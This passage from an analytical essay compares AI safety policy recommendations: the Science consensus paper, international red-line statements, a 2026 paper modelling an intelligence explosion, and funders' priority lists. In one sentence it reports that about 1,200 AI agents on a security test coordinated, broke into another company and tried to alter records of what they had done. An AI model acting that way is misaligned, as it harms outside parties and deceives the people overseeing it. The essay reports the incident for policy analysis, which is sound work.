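| Worrying capabilities | Governments must be ready to pause development | Governments must be ready to halt both development and deployment |
| Research problems | Five | Nine, including society's resilience |
| Safety's share of research budgets | At least a third | At least a third |

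In the surveys, support often fell when a recommendation became more demanding. This paper's text became more demanding between versions, but all 24 original authors stayed, and Trevor Darrell, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, joined them. This is some evidence that they supported more than the mild wording of 2023, but not strong evidence, because an academic would have to object strongly to a clause to take their name off a paper that *Science* is about to publish.

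### A consensus paper about a lack of consensus

The Oxford press release leaves out the lack of consensus that the authors acknowledge in their abstract. It calls the work "an expert consensus paper" and claims that such a large and international group had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. A reader would probably think that the field had reached a consensus.

The claim to be first is also doubtful. In October 2023, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including six of the *Science* authors, had already issued a joint statement with many of the same requests. That group was smaller, so the claim may be true if "such a large" is read strictly.

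Individual authors expressed different views of AI in their press release comments, though all had backed the same text. Philip Torr, an engineer at Oxford, expects the benefits of AI to outweigh the harms if people are careful, and counts control of society by governments and industry among the biggest immediate risks. The historian Yuval Noah Harari writes about human extinction. Stuart Russell says the paper calls for strict regulation, not voluntary codes written by industry, though the paper also asks companies to make voluntary commitments in the meantime. Frank Hutter wants more AI research, with low barriers for academics who work on less capable open-source systems.

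These views don't contradict each other, but they would lead to different choices. Someone who mainly fears an overbearing state might hesitate to let it license AI, while someone who mainly fears extinction might readily accept that risk. The signatures don't show how any author weighed the two fears. The comments are an imperfect guide too, since the longer press release attributes a passage about spaceflight, nuclear weapons and the internet to Jeff Clune, while a University of Oxford news page with the same title attributes it to Jan Brauner.

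The press release also describes the authors as leading academic experts, which is accurate but omits some authors' ties to industry and government. According to the paper's declaration of interests, Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy until 2023, Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and David Krueger had worked for the British government's AI task force. Such connections can inform a recommendation as well as bias it, and they don't all influence it in the same direction.

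### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The October 2023 statement came from the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings of senior scientists from China and the West that the Safe AI Forum organises. Participants discuss a problem in private for a few days and then sign a short public statement. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It credits those conferences with influencing several arms control treaties.

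| Meeting | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Registration of highly capable models, independent audits, red lines that trigger a shutdown, a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines: copying or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving people about any of these |
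| Venice | September 2024 | International emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, independent research on safety and verification |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Assurances of safety before release, global red lines that others can verify, research on AI that is safe by design |

The dates of the first two meetings come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The report lists 19 names for Ditchley, including Yoshua Bengio, Russell, Hadfield, Dawn Song, Ya-Qin Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. All six also co-wrote the *Science* paper, whose first version appeared the same month. The demand for a third of research budgets appears in both texts, but because of this overlap, they do not represent two separate groups of experts.

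Many of the same people took part in the later meetings. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Hinton as a signatory of the second and third. Both also attended the Shanghai meeting. The group there focused on the danger of AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

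Red lines suit this kind of meeting because scientists from rival countries can agree that no AI should help a terrorist make a nerve agent, even if they disagree on who should regulate AI companies, or how. It is harder to verify compliance, which a government would need to do if it suspected a rival of crossing a red line. The Venice and Shanghai statements both address verification more than the Beijing statement does.

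The Beijing line on self-improvement has already become difficult to apply. It rules out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it, and the signatories meant this to cover building new systems of similar or greater ability. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level human supervision. It is unclear whether that supervision is sufficient, because the statement doesn't specify how much a human must approve or how much of the work a human must do.

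### The 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) addresses automated research. Seven of its 22 authors also co-wrote the *Science* paper, including Hinton, Bengio and Sören Mindermann. This time the group also included senior company staff: Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft. All three signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

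They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up AI progress so much that advances which would otherwise take years take months or less. Once AI systems can do the work of expert researchers, a developer can run many of them at once. OpenAI can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and models have used about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so that output would equal the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they estimate between 2 million and 200 million virtual researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. These virtual researchers would then build better AI, which would enlarge the virtual workforce again.

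Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. The supplement to the paper expresses this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. A larger λ means extra researchers add more, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r, so growth accelerates only if r > 1.

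Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

The calculation is very sensitive to r. In two of the three areas, the 90% intervals for r include values below 1, at which progress would slow down. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from better hardware. With infinitely many doublings instead of nine, the total would still be only about 19 months, at which point the equation predicts infinite progress. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down at such extremes, and that an explosion driven by software alone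 may be impossible if research experiments need ever more computing power.

The paper therefore shows that an intelligence explosion is consistent with the evidence, which is all it claims. The signatories' prominence adds little to this part of the paper. They include a philosopher, legal scholars and pioneers of machine learning, and several of them probably relied on their co-authors for the economics, as is normal in a paper with many authors. The calculation therefore did not have 22 independent checks, despite the 22 signatures. The evidence on oversight and security, where the signatories have more direct experience, is less theoretical. The paper describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work separately on a security test in July 2026, coordinated over a message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

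### What the 2026 authors ask of governments

The first priority is to find out what is happening inside the companies, because developers use their most advanced systems internally first and outsiders may not notice how much research they have automated. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and auditors on three matters:

- how likely an explosion is, including how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers;
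- whether one has begun, judged by the share of research that AI does and the pace of progress;
- whether people are still in control, including who supervises the AI and what incidents have occurred.

Outside bodies could also evaluate systems before a company uses them internally, or place their own staff in the company. American regulators already station inspectors at nuclear power plants.

The second priority is to develop ways to steer and slow the process. Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could require companies to run some automated research on networks with no outside connection, and could plan with data centre operators how to pause particular research jobs. To make war less likely, countries could share information about incidents, rehearse a crisis in war games, and develop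 ways to verify a future agreement on the pace of progress. The authors warn that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

The third priority is preparing society, which includes emergency plans for mass job losses or a loss of control, medical defences against AI-assisted pathogens, and protection against the government. Officials could be required to use AI that follows the law, and citizens could get AI tools that help them detect and contest unlawful uses. The *Science* paper discussed limits on government power much less.

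Overall, the 2026 paper expresses more alarm than the 2024 *Science* paper but makes weaker demands. The *Science* paper says that regulators should require certain measures and that governments must be prepared to halt development. In the 2026 paper, most of the specific measures follow the phrase "should consider". A person could agree that governments should consider a limit on capability growth and still oppose every actual proposal for one. The 2026 paper also doesn't ask for a fixed share of research budgets or legal liability for developers. The text doesn't show why its demands are weaker. Company staff may have been unwilling to sign anything firmer, or the group may have been less sure of remedies for something that has never happened.

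Some of this caution disappeared as the paper reached a wider audience. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" in its summary, among the ways to act on priorities that policymakers should pursue urgently. InfoCom wrote in its headline that researchers are asking for state control. The paper's own wording is the best guide to what Pachocki or Clark agreed to.

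### The employees' letter

Two months earlier, Pachocki and Clark had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement by employees of leading AI companies that appeared on 28 July 2026. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A copy of the signatory list saved that day by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Of these signatories, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 signatories. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories want the ability to slow down if it becomes necessary, and leave open who would decide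 that it has. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes this as a request for help with a slowdown plan, though The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories don't ask anyone to stop or pause. The number of signatures is impressive mainly because the signatories' employers would have to do the slowing down. The list also shows how much scientists and companies now overlap, since two of the 25 *Science* authors, Anca Dragan and Dawn Song, appear on it as vice-presidents at Google and Meta.

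### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

These signatories all took the possibility of extremely capable AI seriously, so they do not include researchers who reject that view altogether. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in the 2026 paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, which cites The Guardian.

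The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that AI will change the world gradually, over decades, and that people and institutions can stay in control of it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to adopt them. Invention can be very fast while adoption remains slow, because a hospital, for example, has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and find out which mistakes a system makes before relying on it.

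Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *Science* paper largely about where safety comes from. They doubt that a developer can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on how people use it. A model that writes a marketing email has no information about whether a fraudster will use the same text. They would put more effort into defences outside the model, such as email filters, secure software and limits on what an AI system may do without a human. Bengio and colleagues would reply that such defences may fail against a system that is better than people at finding ways around them. The main point in dispute is whether AI will become that capable, and whether it could do so before defenders have equally good tools.

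Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make resilience the main aim of AI policy, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly. They also want policymakers to reduce their uncertainty by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and where it fails. The measures they recommend include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and help for defenders who want to adopt AI.

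Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations, such as licensing developers or restricting open-weight models. They expect these rules to become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, to concentrate power, and to leave society dependent on a few companies, any of which could fail. If they are right about AI, some of the *Science* paper's strongest measures would make the world less safe, but if they are wrong, resilience alone could be far too little. Both lists include incident reports and whistleblower protections.

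### What the opponents agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The article lists views the two groups share, although they disagree on nearly every question that matters for forecasting AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon far surpasses humans.

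The two sides agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that alignment is still unsolved, and that AI should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. They support transparency, auditing and reporting by AI companies, and want governments to be able to track the industry's activities. They also agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without expecting an intelligence explosion, since it can be reasonable to guard against an unlikely event.

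Agreement like this is stronger evidence for an outsider than another signature from an ally. Suppose a group of experts endorses 80% of useful measures and 40% of useless ones, and a particular measure is as likely to be useful as not. One endorsement raises the odds that it is useful to 2 to 1. If a second group starts from the same assumptions and always reaches the same conclusions, its endorsement leaves the odds at 2 to 1. If the second group makes its mistakes independently, the odds rise to 4 to 1. The *Science* paper could be wrong about audits because everyone who wrote it overestimates how soon AI will be dangerous, but Narayanan and Kapoor can't be wrong for that reason.

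The two sides' mistakes aren't fully independent, because both are American specialists who read each other's work. Kapoor and Narayanan contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, and Chan and colleagues cite a study the pair co-wrote on how unreliable AI agents can be. Lists of common ground also tend to use general wording, for the same reason that surveys and conferences do. "Auditing is beneficial", for example, doesn't specify what auditors may see, who pays them, or whether they can stop a release.

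Even so, the list separates two parts of the 2026 paper that its signatories endorsed together. Sceptics and believers both want governments to know how far companies have automated AI research. The article contains no agreement on licensing developers, restricting open-weight models or capping the growth of capabilities, the measures that depend most on whether the believers' forecast is right.

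## Lists published by funders

Narayanan and Kapoor found common ground with their opponents by writing an article with them. A foundation that wants to fund measures that make sense on both views usually has to identify them itself. One employee or a small team usually chooses them, without a vote. The resulting list can still matter more than a survey, because people can get paid to work on the items.

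Staff at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, have published their changing views since 2020. That year the funder had no list of policy goals for AI. In 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety work.

### Grants without a list

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's work on AI governance, opened his 2020 account of that work with an example of what philanthropy can achieve. After the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. One of its reports impressed the American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help the former Soviet states dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

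Those foundations could be fairly sure that fewer unguarded warheads would be good. Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* explained that in AI it was often unclear whether achieving a goal would help or hurt. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe or favour development in countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a struggle over fixed resources or leave too little time to prepare.

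He calls this "sign uncertainty", and it can make a grant much less attractive. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Now suppose that half of the 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × (−100) = 10

Each unit now costs $100,000. The grant still does more good than harm on average, but a foundation with better options would turn it down.

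The foundation therefore paid mostly for things that would be useful whichever goals turned out to be right. It funded research into how AI might develop and which goals would help, including work at GovAI, which later ran the 2023 survey. It also funded training for people entering the field, advice for governments, and work on the few goals it already favoured, such as better methods for gaining high confidence in AI systems. Muehlhauser wrote that the foundation had no concrete list of such goals because its expectations were still changing too much.

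In 2021 he reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people who worked on AI governance for the sake of the long-term future. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier, possibly because more people had formed views. He still saw a case for funding some lines of alignment research, studies that might settle the strategic questions, and the careers of people who could be influential later.

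Muehlhauser also wrote that the foundation could put large sums behind a goal without agreement among experts, as long as its own view was clear enough. He still took the experts' disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard. A funder can therefore act on a goal that experts disagree about, whereas a survey or conference would have no consensus to publish.

### Actions meant to help on either view

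Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, looked for actions that would be good despite this uncertainty. His *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021) describes two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific and technological research. People in the "caution" frame fear that a rushed or reckless transition would be bad for everyone, so they want more time and more cooperation between countries. People in the "competition" frame care most about who develops this AI first. They may want to speed up AI development in less authoritarian countries, which looks harmful from the "caution" frame.

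Karnofsky took both frames seriously and couldn't say which mattered more. Under the heading "Robustly helpful actions", he listed four things that he thought were clearly valuable anyway:

- technical research on alignment;
- research on strategic questions, such as how hard alignment is and how soon very powerful AI will arrive;
- helping governments and societies to have better, more inclusive values and more thoughtful decision-makers;
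- spreading ideas and building communities of people who take the risks seriously.

He included alignment research because it would either reduce the danger or show how large it was. Even specialists disagreed about how large the danger was. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, some put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. He reasoned similarly that helping one country get ahead could turn out well or badly, but that if some country was going to lead, it should be one with a decent government.

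The list included donating, but with a question mark. Karnofsky thought that even $1 trillion sent to the right place would not let people stop worrying, because too few people were paying attention and there were too few clear plans. In *Call to Vigilance*, the last essay in the series, he therefore asked readers not to rush to act. He suggested that they take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise learn about the relevant fields and move into careers where they might be useful later.

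The four items are not equally robust. Both camps could use better answers to the strategic questions, but a convinced supporter of the competition frame would see Karnofsky's community building as recruitment for the other side, because he wanted communities of people who take the caution frame seriously and put the whole world's future ahead of their own country's lead in AI. The case for alignment research also turned out to be conditional. By 2023, Muehlhauser was warning that if a government didn't specify carefully what kind of research it was funding, AI capabilities could pull further ahead of the methods for controlling and testing them.

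### Karnofsky's advice to companies and governments

In February 2023, Karnofsky published separate lists for companies and governments. *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (2023) concentrates on steps with limited downsides that would be useful in many possible futures, starting with alignment research, strong security and safety standards. He argued that security could take years to build, and that a careful company's restraint achieves little if a careless one can steal its model. A company could start on standards by writing down in advance what a dangerous system would be able to do, and what it would do if it saw those abilities.

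He also wanted companies to avoid hype because he thought flashy demonstrations attract money and careless competitors before anyone is ready. This was his best guess, and he acknowledged counterarguments, including that hype helps the public see what is coming.

The most unusual items prepare a company to lose money on purpose. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous system, so Karnofsky suggested legal forms that give directors more freedom, such as a public benefit corporation. He also suggested that companies:

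- discuss in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, and when they would go to the government;
- choose employees and investors who would accept such decisions;
- make public or internal commitments, generally non-binding ones because nobody can predict the circumstances well enough.

Companies also had to raise money, hire well and stay at the leading edge, since a careful company that falls behind has little influence. Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. These ties may bear on his view that careful companies should succeed.

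He was less enthusiastic about some measures that companies advertise as public-spirited, including blocking offensive content and releasing models openly. When a company said it had made a decision for humanity's benefit, he often asked himself whether it would have done the same just to make money. That question is useful for any company practice on a consensus list, though a profitable practice can still reduce risk.

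Governments got a shorter and more nervous list. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that governments find it much harder than companies to get rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that they were too attached to the competition frame. His first suggestion was to avoid premature action, including more research on making AI more capable. He then suggested that governments hire and educate people who understand the risks, gather intelligence on other countries' AI, fund alignment research, support information security, and keep options open for regulating later. (He also advised voters to avoid putting terrible people in power.)

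### Twelve ideas for American policy

Less than eight weeks later, in April 2023, Muehlhauser published twelve ideas that went much further. Each is listed below with its purpose.

| Idea | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Control exports of the most capable models, and limit some access to them over the internet | Slow the spread of dangerous models, including smaller copies trained on their answers |
| Require security features on advanced chips | Check compliance with rules, limit how people use chips, and allow remote shutdown |
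| Track advanced chips and license large clusters of them | Show the government who could train a dangerous model |
| Track and license the development of the most capable models | Show who is training one, and control its spread |
| Require strict information security, including during training | Prevent theft and leaks |
| Require safety tests, some by an independent auditor | Examine the most capable models more strictly than others |
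| Fund particular kinds of research on alignment, on how models work inside, and on evaluation | Help safety methods keep up with capabilities |
| Fund defensive research on information security | Prevent theft and leaks |
| Create a narrow antitrust safe harbour | Let developers cooperate on safety and security |
| Require reports of certain incidents | Find out where the dangers are |
| Clarify developers' liability for concrete harms | Give developers a reason to invest in safety |
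| Create ways to shut down large clusters and training runs quickly | Stop an emergency |

Muehlhauser described his view of the strategic situation as similar to Karnofsky's, and their lists overlap on alignment research and information security. But Karnofsky mostly wanted governments to keep their options open, while Muehlhauser wanted them to license AI development. Muehlhauser thought that the United States usually over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. He made an exception for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

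Two colleagues who hold similar views about AI could therefore disagree on what governments should do about it, because much depends on how far each trusts a government to write good rules and repeal bad ones. An action can seem sound under a wide range of views about AI and still depend on a particular view of government.

### How four of the ideas would work

Several of the other measures depend on tracking chips, because a developer could otherwise escape them by training on undeclared chips. Training a leading model at reasonable cost takes a large number of advanced chips in one place. Muehlhauser proposes that the government track chips above a performance threshold, such as the one in the American export controls of October 2022, and require a licence to assemble a large cluster. Officials would then know who could train a dangerous model before anyone did so.

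A licence to develop a model would cover what the developer does with the chips. The state could require strong security or an outside test before granting a licence, and it could refuse to grant one. Muehlhauser argued that security requirements would be hard to implement if officials didn't know who was building these models. But he didn't specify what a developer would have to show to get a licence, which determines whether licensing is a formality or close to a ban.

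The economist Tyler Cowen raised this problem when he reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023). He could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones also need regulatory consent and progress hasn't suffered much. But he couldn't tell how strict the standards for tracking, licensing, security and testing would be, or who would set them. He rejected the security features on chips as a plan for a "complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned".

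Incident reporting would restrict developers much less. A company that has narrowly avoided an accident has reason to keep quiet, because publicity could drive away customers. The confidential reports that Muehlhauser proposes would reduce that risk, and a regulator that receives similar reports from several companies can notice a pattern that no single company could see. Besides aviation, his models include the rules for reporting data breaches and software vulnerabilities. But confidentiality would also prevent outside researchers from checking whether the regulator acts on what it learns.

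The antitrust safe harbour addresses an obstacle that participants in GovAI's 2023 workshop also named. For example, two developers that agreed to delay their releases until both had passed a safety test might worry about being sued. A safe harbour would state which kinds of cooperation are lawful. It would have to be narrow, or companies could present an agreement to keep out competitors as a safety measure. Whether developers need it is disputed, because some cooperation may already be legal.

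### Muehlhauser's doubts and omissions

Muehlhauser attached unusually strong warnings to his ideas. He wrote that none had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do more harm than good, even if his basic picture was right. As far as he knew, none was detailed enough for a government to implement immediately. He explained little of his reasoning and said the post shouldn't convince anyone.

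The foundation had no concrete list of goals in 2020, but Muehlhauser had a list of twelve in 2023. Although he wrote that much had changed and mentioned recent advances in AI, he didn't explain what had persuaded him of each idea.

Muehlhauser explained more about what he left out. A year earlier, he had weakly favoured boosting the American AI industry through subsidies for chip factories or funding for AI research. Recent analyses had shifted him towards the opposite view, partly because such spending probably brings powerful AI closer, though he said that more analysis could change his mind back. Skilled immigration might be an exception, because it moves talent between countries instead of creating more of it. Cowen complained that the list regulated companies but left government subsidies alone. Muehlhauser's footnote partly answers this complaint, though he didn't propose abolishing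 any subsidy.

Muehlhauser also omitted laws whose only benefit would be to slow AI down, such as a stricter copyright rule for training data. He thought being able to slow progress later, in the most dangerous period, mattered more than slowing it in 2023. He believed the world needed global regulation but hadn't seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective, so he preferred that the United States act first and then persuade other countries. He guessed that a national research cloud, which would give more researchers access to computing power, would be unhelpful because it would let more people train dangerous models.

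These explanations are more useful than many entries in the main list. They show which consideration was decisive and how close the decision was, so a reader who disagrees knows what to challenge first.

### From ideas to a funding programme

In 2024 the foundation invited applications for work in six areas. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance covers:

- technical AI governance, such as model evaluations, security standards and ways to monitor chips;
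- policy development, meaning government proposals with enough detail for policymakers to debate and implement;
- the policies of leading AI companies, including incident reporting, third-party audits and "if-then" commitments;
- international governance;
- law, including liability and antitrust;
- strategic analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe and how soon.

Several of the twelve ideas fit into these areas. The foundation wanted applicants to supply the detail that Muehlhauser's list lacked, but they didn't have to support the ideas, and a researcher could apply for money to argue that a popular proposal was unworkable or unwise. A first grant would typically be between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years. The foundation would consider, among other things, whether the project had a plausible way to reduce catastrophic risks and whether the applicant understood how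 it could go wrong.

By 2025 the foundation had a broader strategy. Berger and Oehlsen divide its work into three parts in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. "Visibility" means finding out what AI systems can do, for example by testing for dangerous capabilities or deception. "Safeguards" are technical and legal protections, such as California's SB 53, a bill that would require large developers to adopt certain safety practices. "Capacity" means training people and building organisations. Berger and Oehlsen emphasise support from both American parties, and say they are typically sceptical of regulation that wouldn't reduce the worst risks.

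They also write that it is very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. In 2021 Karnofsky worried that people would overrate this concern. The two positions are compatible, since a country can protect its lead by preventing theft instead of racing. Still, a supporter of the competition frame would prefer the foundation's 2025 position to Karnofsky's essay.

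Funding has since grown rapidly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

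An item gets far less checking this way than in a survey of 51 people or a conference of 100. The foundation accepts this because it thinks transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within a few years. A mistaken grant also does less damage than a mistaken law, since the foundation can decline to renew it.

The growth has changed what robustness means in practice. Most of the foundation's AI teams hedge across timelines, while one plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. A grant therefore doesn't have to make sense on every view, as long as the grants together cover the likely ones. A foundation with a billion dollars can do this much more easily than a government can, because laws based on opposite assumptions would interfere with each other in a way that grants don't.

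### Other funders and list-makers

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, is another large funder of AI safety. In a comment under the heading *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a writer who is apparently Tallinn describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that prominent founders could easily raise the money elsewhere, that he can give more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI progresses quickly. The investments are therefore a hedge, because they pay best if AI progresses quickly, which is the situation he fears. A slowdown of AI would also cost him money. He calls the criticism of his investments fair and says he is open to improving the policy.

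Muehlhauser's list recommends what governments should do, while Tallinn's policy concerns where the money comes from. Both funders have a connection to Anthropic, and Muehlhauser sat on its board in 2023 without pay or shares. This shared connection is one reason not to treat agreement between them as independent.

New funders may add some variety. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces a fund with a full-time team in 2026, though the fund's head previously ran AI grantmaking at another foundation.

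The search for robust actions has also spread beyond funders. In *What would actually reduce AI risk*, Todd looks for measures that help, or at least do little harm, "according to many perspectives". To find them, he identifies points of agreement among the people he most respects in the field. His choice of people affects the result, as the choice of respondents does in a survey, but readers can't examine it. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has become much more confident that there is useful work to do. In 2021 he had four robustly helpful actions and some doubts about donating. In a later interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he lists 39 projects he would like to see.

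### Funders and the experts in the surveys

A funder's list can help produce the agreement that researchers later measure. Open Philanthropy was funding GovAI by 2020, three years before GovAI asked 51 experts what AGI labs should do. Open Philanthropy's 2024 request for proposals gives research fellowships at GovAI and a fellowship at IAPS, the think tank behind the survey on research priorities, as examples of work it could fund. It also lists third-party audits, model evaluations and incident reporting as company policies worth developing. If the next survey finds strong support for these policies, some respondents will probably have built their careers on such grants.

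This doesn't mean that anyone answers dishonestly or that the foundation pays for opinions. According to Berger and Oehlsen, it funded researchers who found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, as well as RAND researchers who found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views. In 2021 Muehlhauser reported that most of the governance grants went to people who, as far as he knew, didn't share the foundation's longtermist outlook.

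The foundation is more likely to exert influence through the subjects it chooses to fund. Its 2024 request excludes governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. The foundation also tells applicants that knowing its perspective will probably improve their chances, although it expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. A scholar who thinks that discrimination by today's systems deserves more attention than future catastrophes would have to find money elsewhere, and might never join the "AGI safety and governance experts" invited to take a survey. More than 20 other philanthropists had asked to hear about grants the foundation recommends, so its judgement also affected some of their giving.

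The foundation has since widened its interests slightly. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a programme on what transformative AI could mean for health and the economy in poorer countries. The programme is worth $10–30 million, which is small compared with a billion dollars.

Future surveys could easily address part of the problem by asking respondents whether a major AI safety funder has supported their work and reporting the two groups separately. If experts without such funding rated audits as highly as experts with it, there would be much less reason to suspect circularity.

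### How the caveats get lost

A tentative list can also gain authority as other people pass it on. *AI Safety Fundamentals*, an introductory course, included the twelve ideas in its governance readings. TYPE III AUDIO narrated the post for the course but left out its seven footnotes, in which Muehlhauser discloses that he sat on Anthropic's board and describes changing his mind about subsidies. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list, places his post among the first few it recommends reading carefully. The 2024 request for proposals cites the governance course of BlueDot Impact, the organisation behind *AI Safety Fundamentals*, as an example of training the foundation could fund.

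None of these sources presents the ideas as settled, and the main caveats are in the body of the post, where a listener would hear them. But newcomers who learn the twelve ideas in a course may well remember them as what the field recommends, and some of those newcomers will later answer surveys as experts.

Such lists are useful enough to justify the risk. Muehlhauser gave a possible threshold for export controls, a training run that uses as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023, while the survey statements refer only to "powerful" models. His ideas were concrete enough for one reader to set up prediction markets on whether the United States would adopt each of them by 2028. He could also write that he had changed his mind within a year and might do so again. A survey average can't include such doubts, and the *Science* paper's 25 authors would have had to agree on whose to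 print.

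## Which recommendations recur across the lists

A recommendation that appears on several lists looks better supported than one that appears on a single list. How much better depends on whether it means the same thing on each list and on how many authors the lists share.

Five lists together cover all four procedures: the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues, the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas.

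### The matching rule

Two lists share an item if they include the same activity, regardless of who would pay for it or whether a law would require it. Voluntary audits and audits required by a regulator therefore count as the same item. In the table, "rated" means that survey respondents scored the practice. "Recommended" means that the list recommends that a company or government carry out the practice, and "research only" means that it recommends only developing better methods. If a practice appears only as part of a broader item, the cell names that item.

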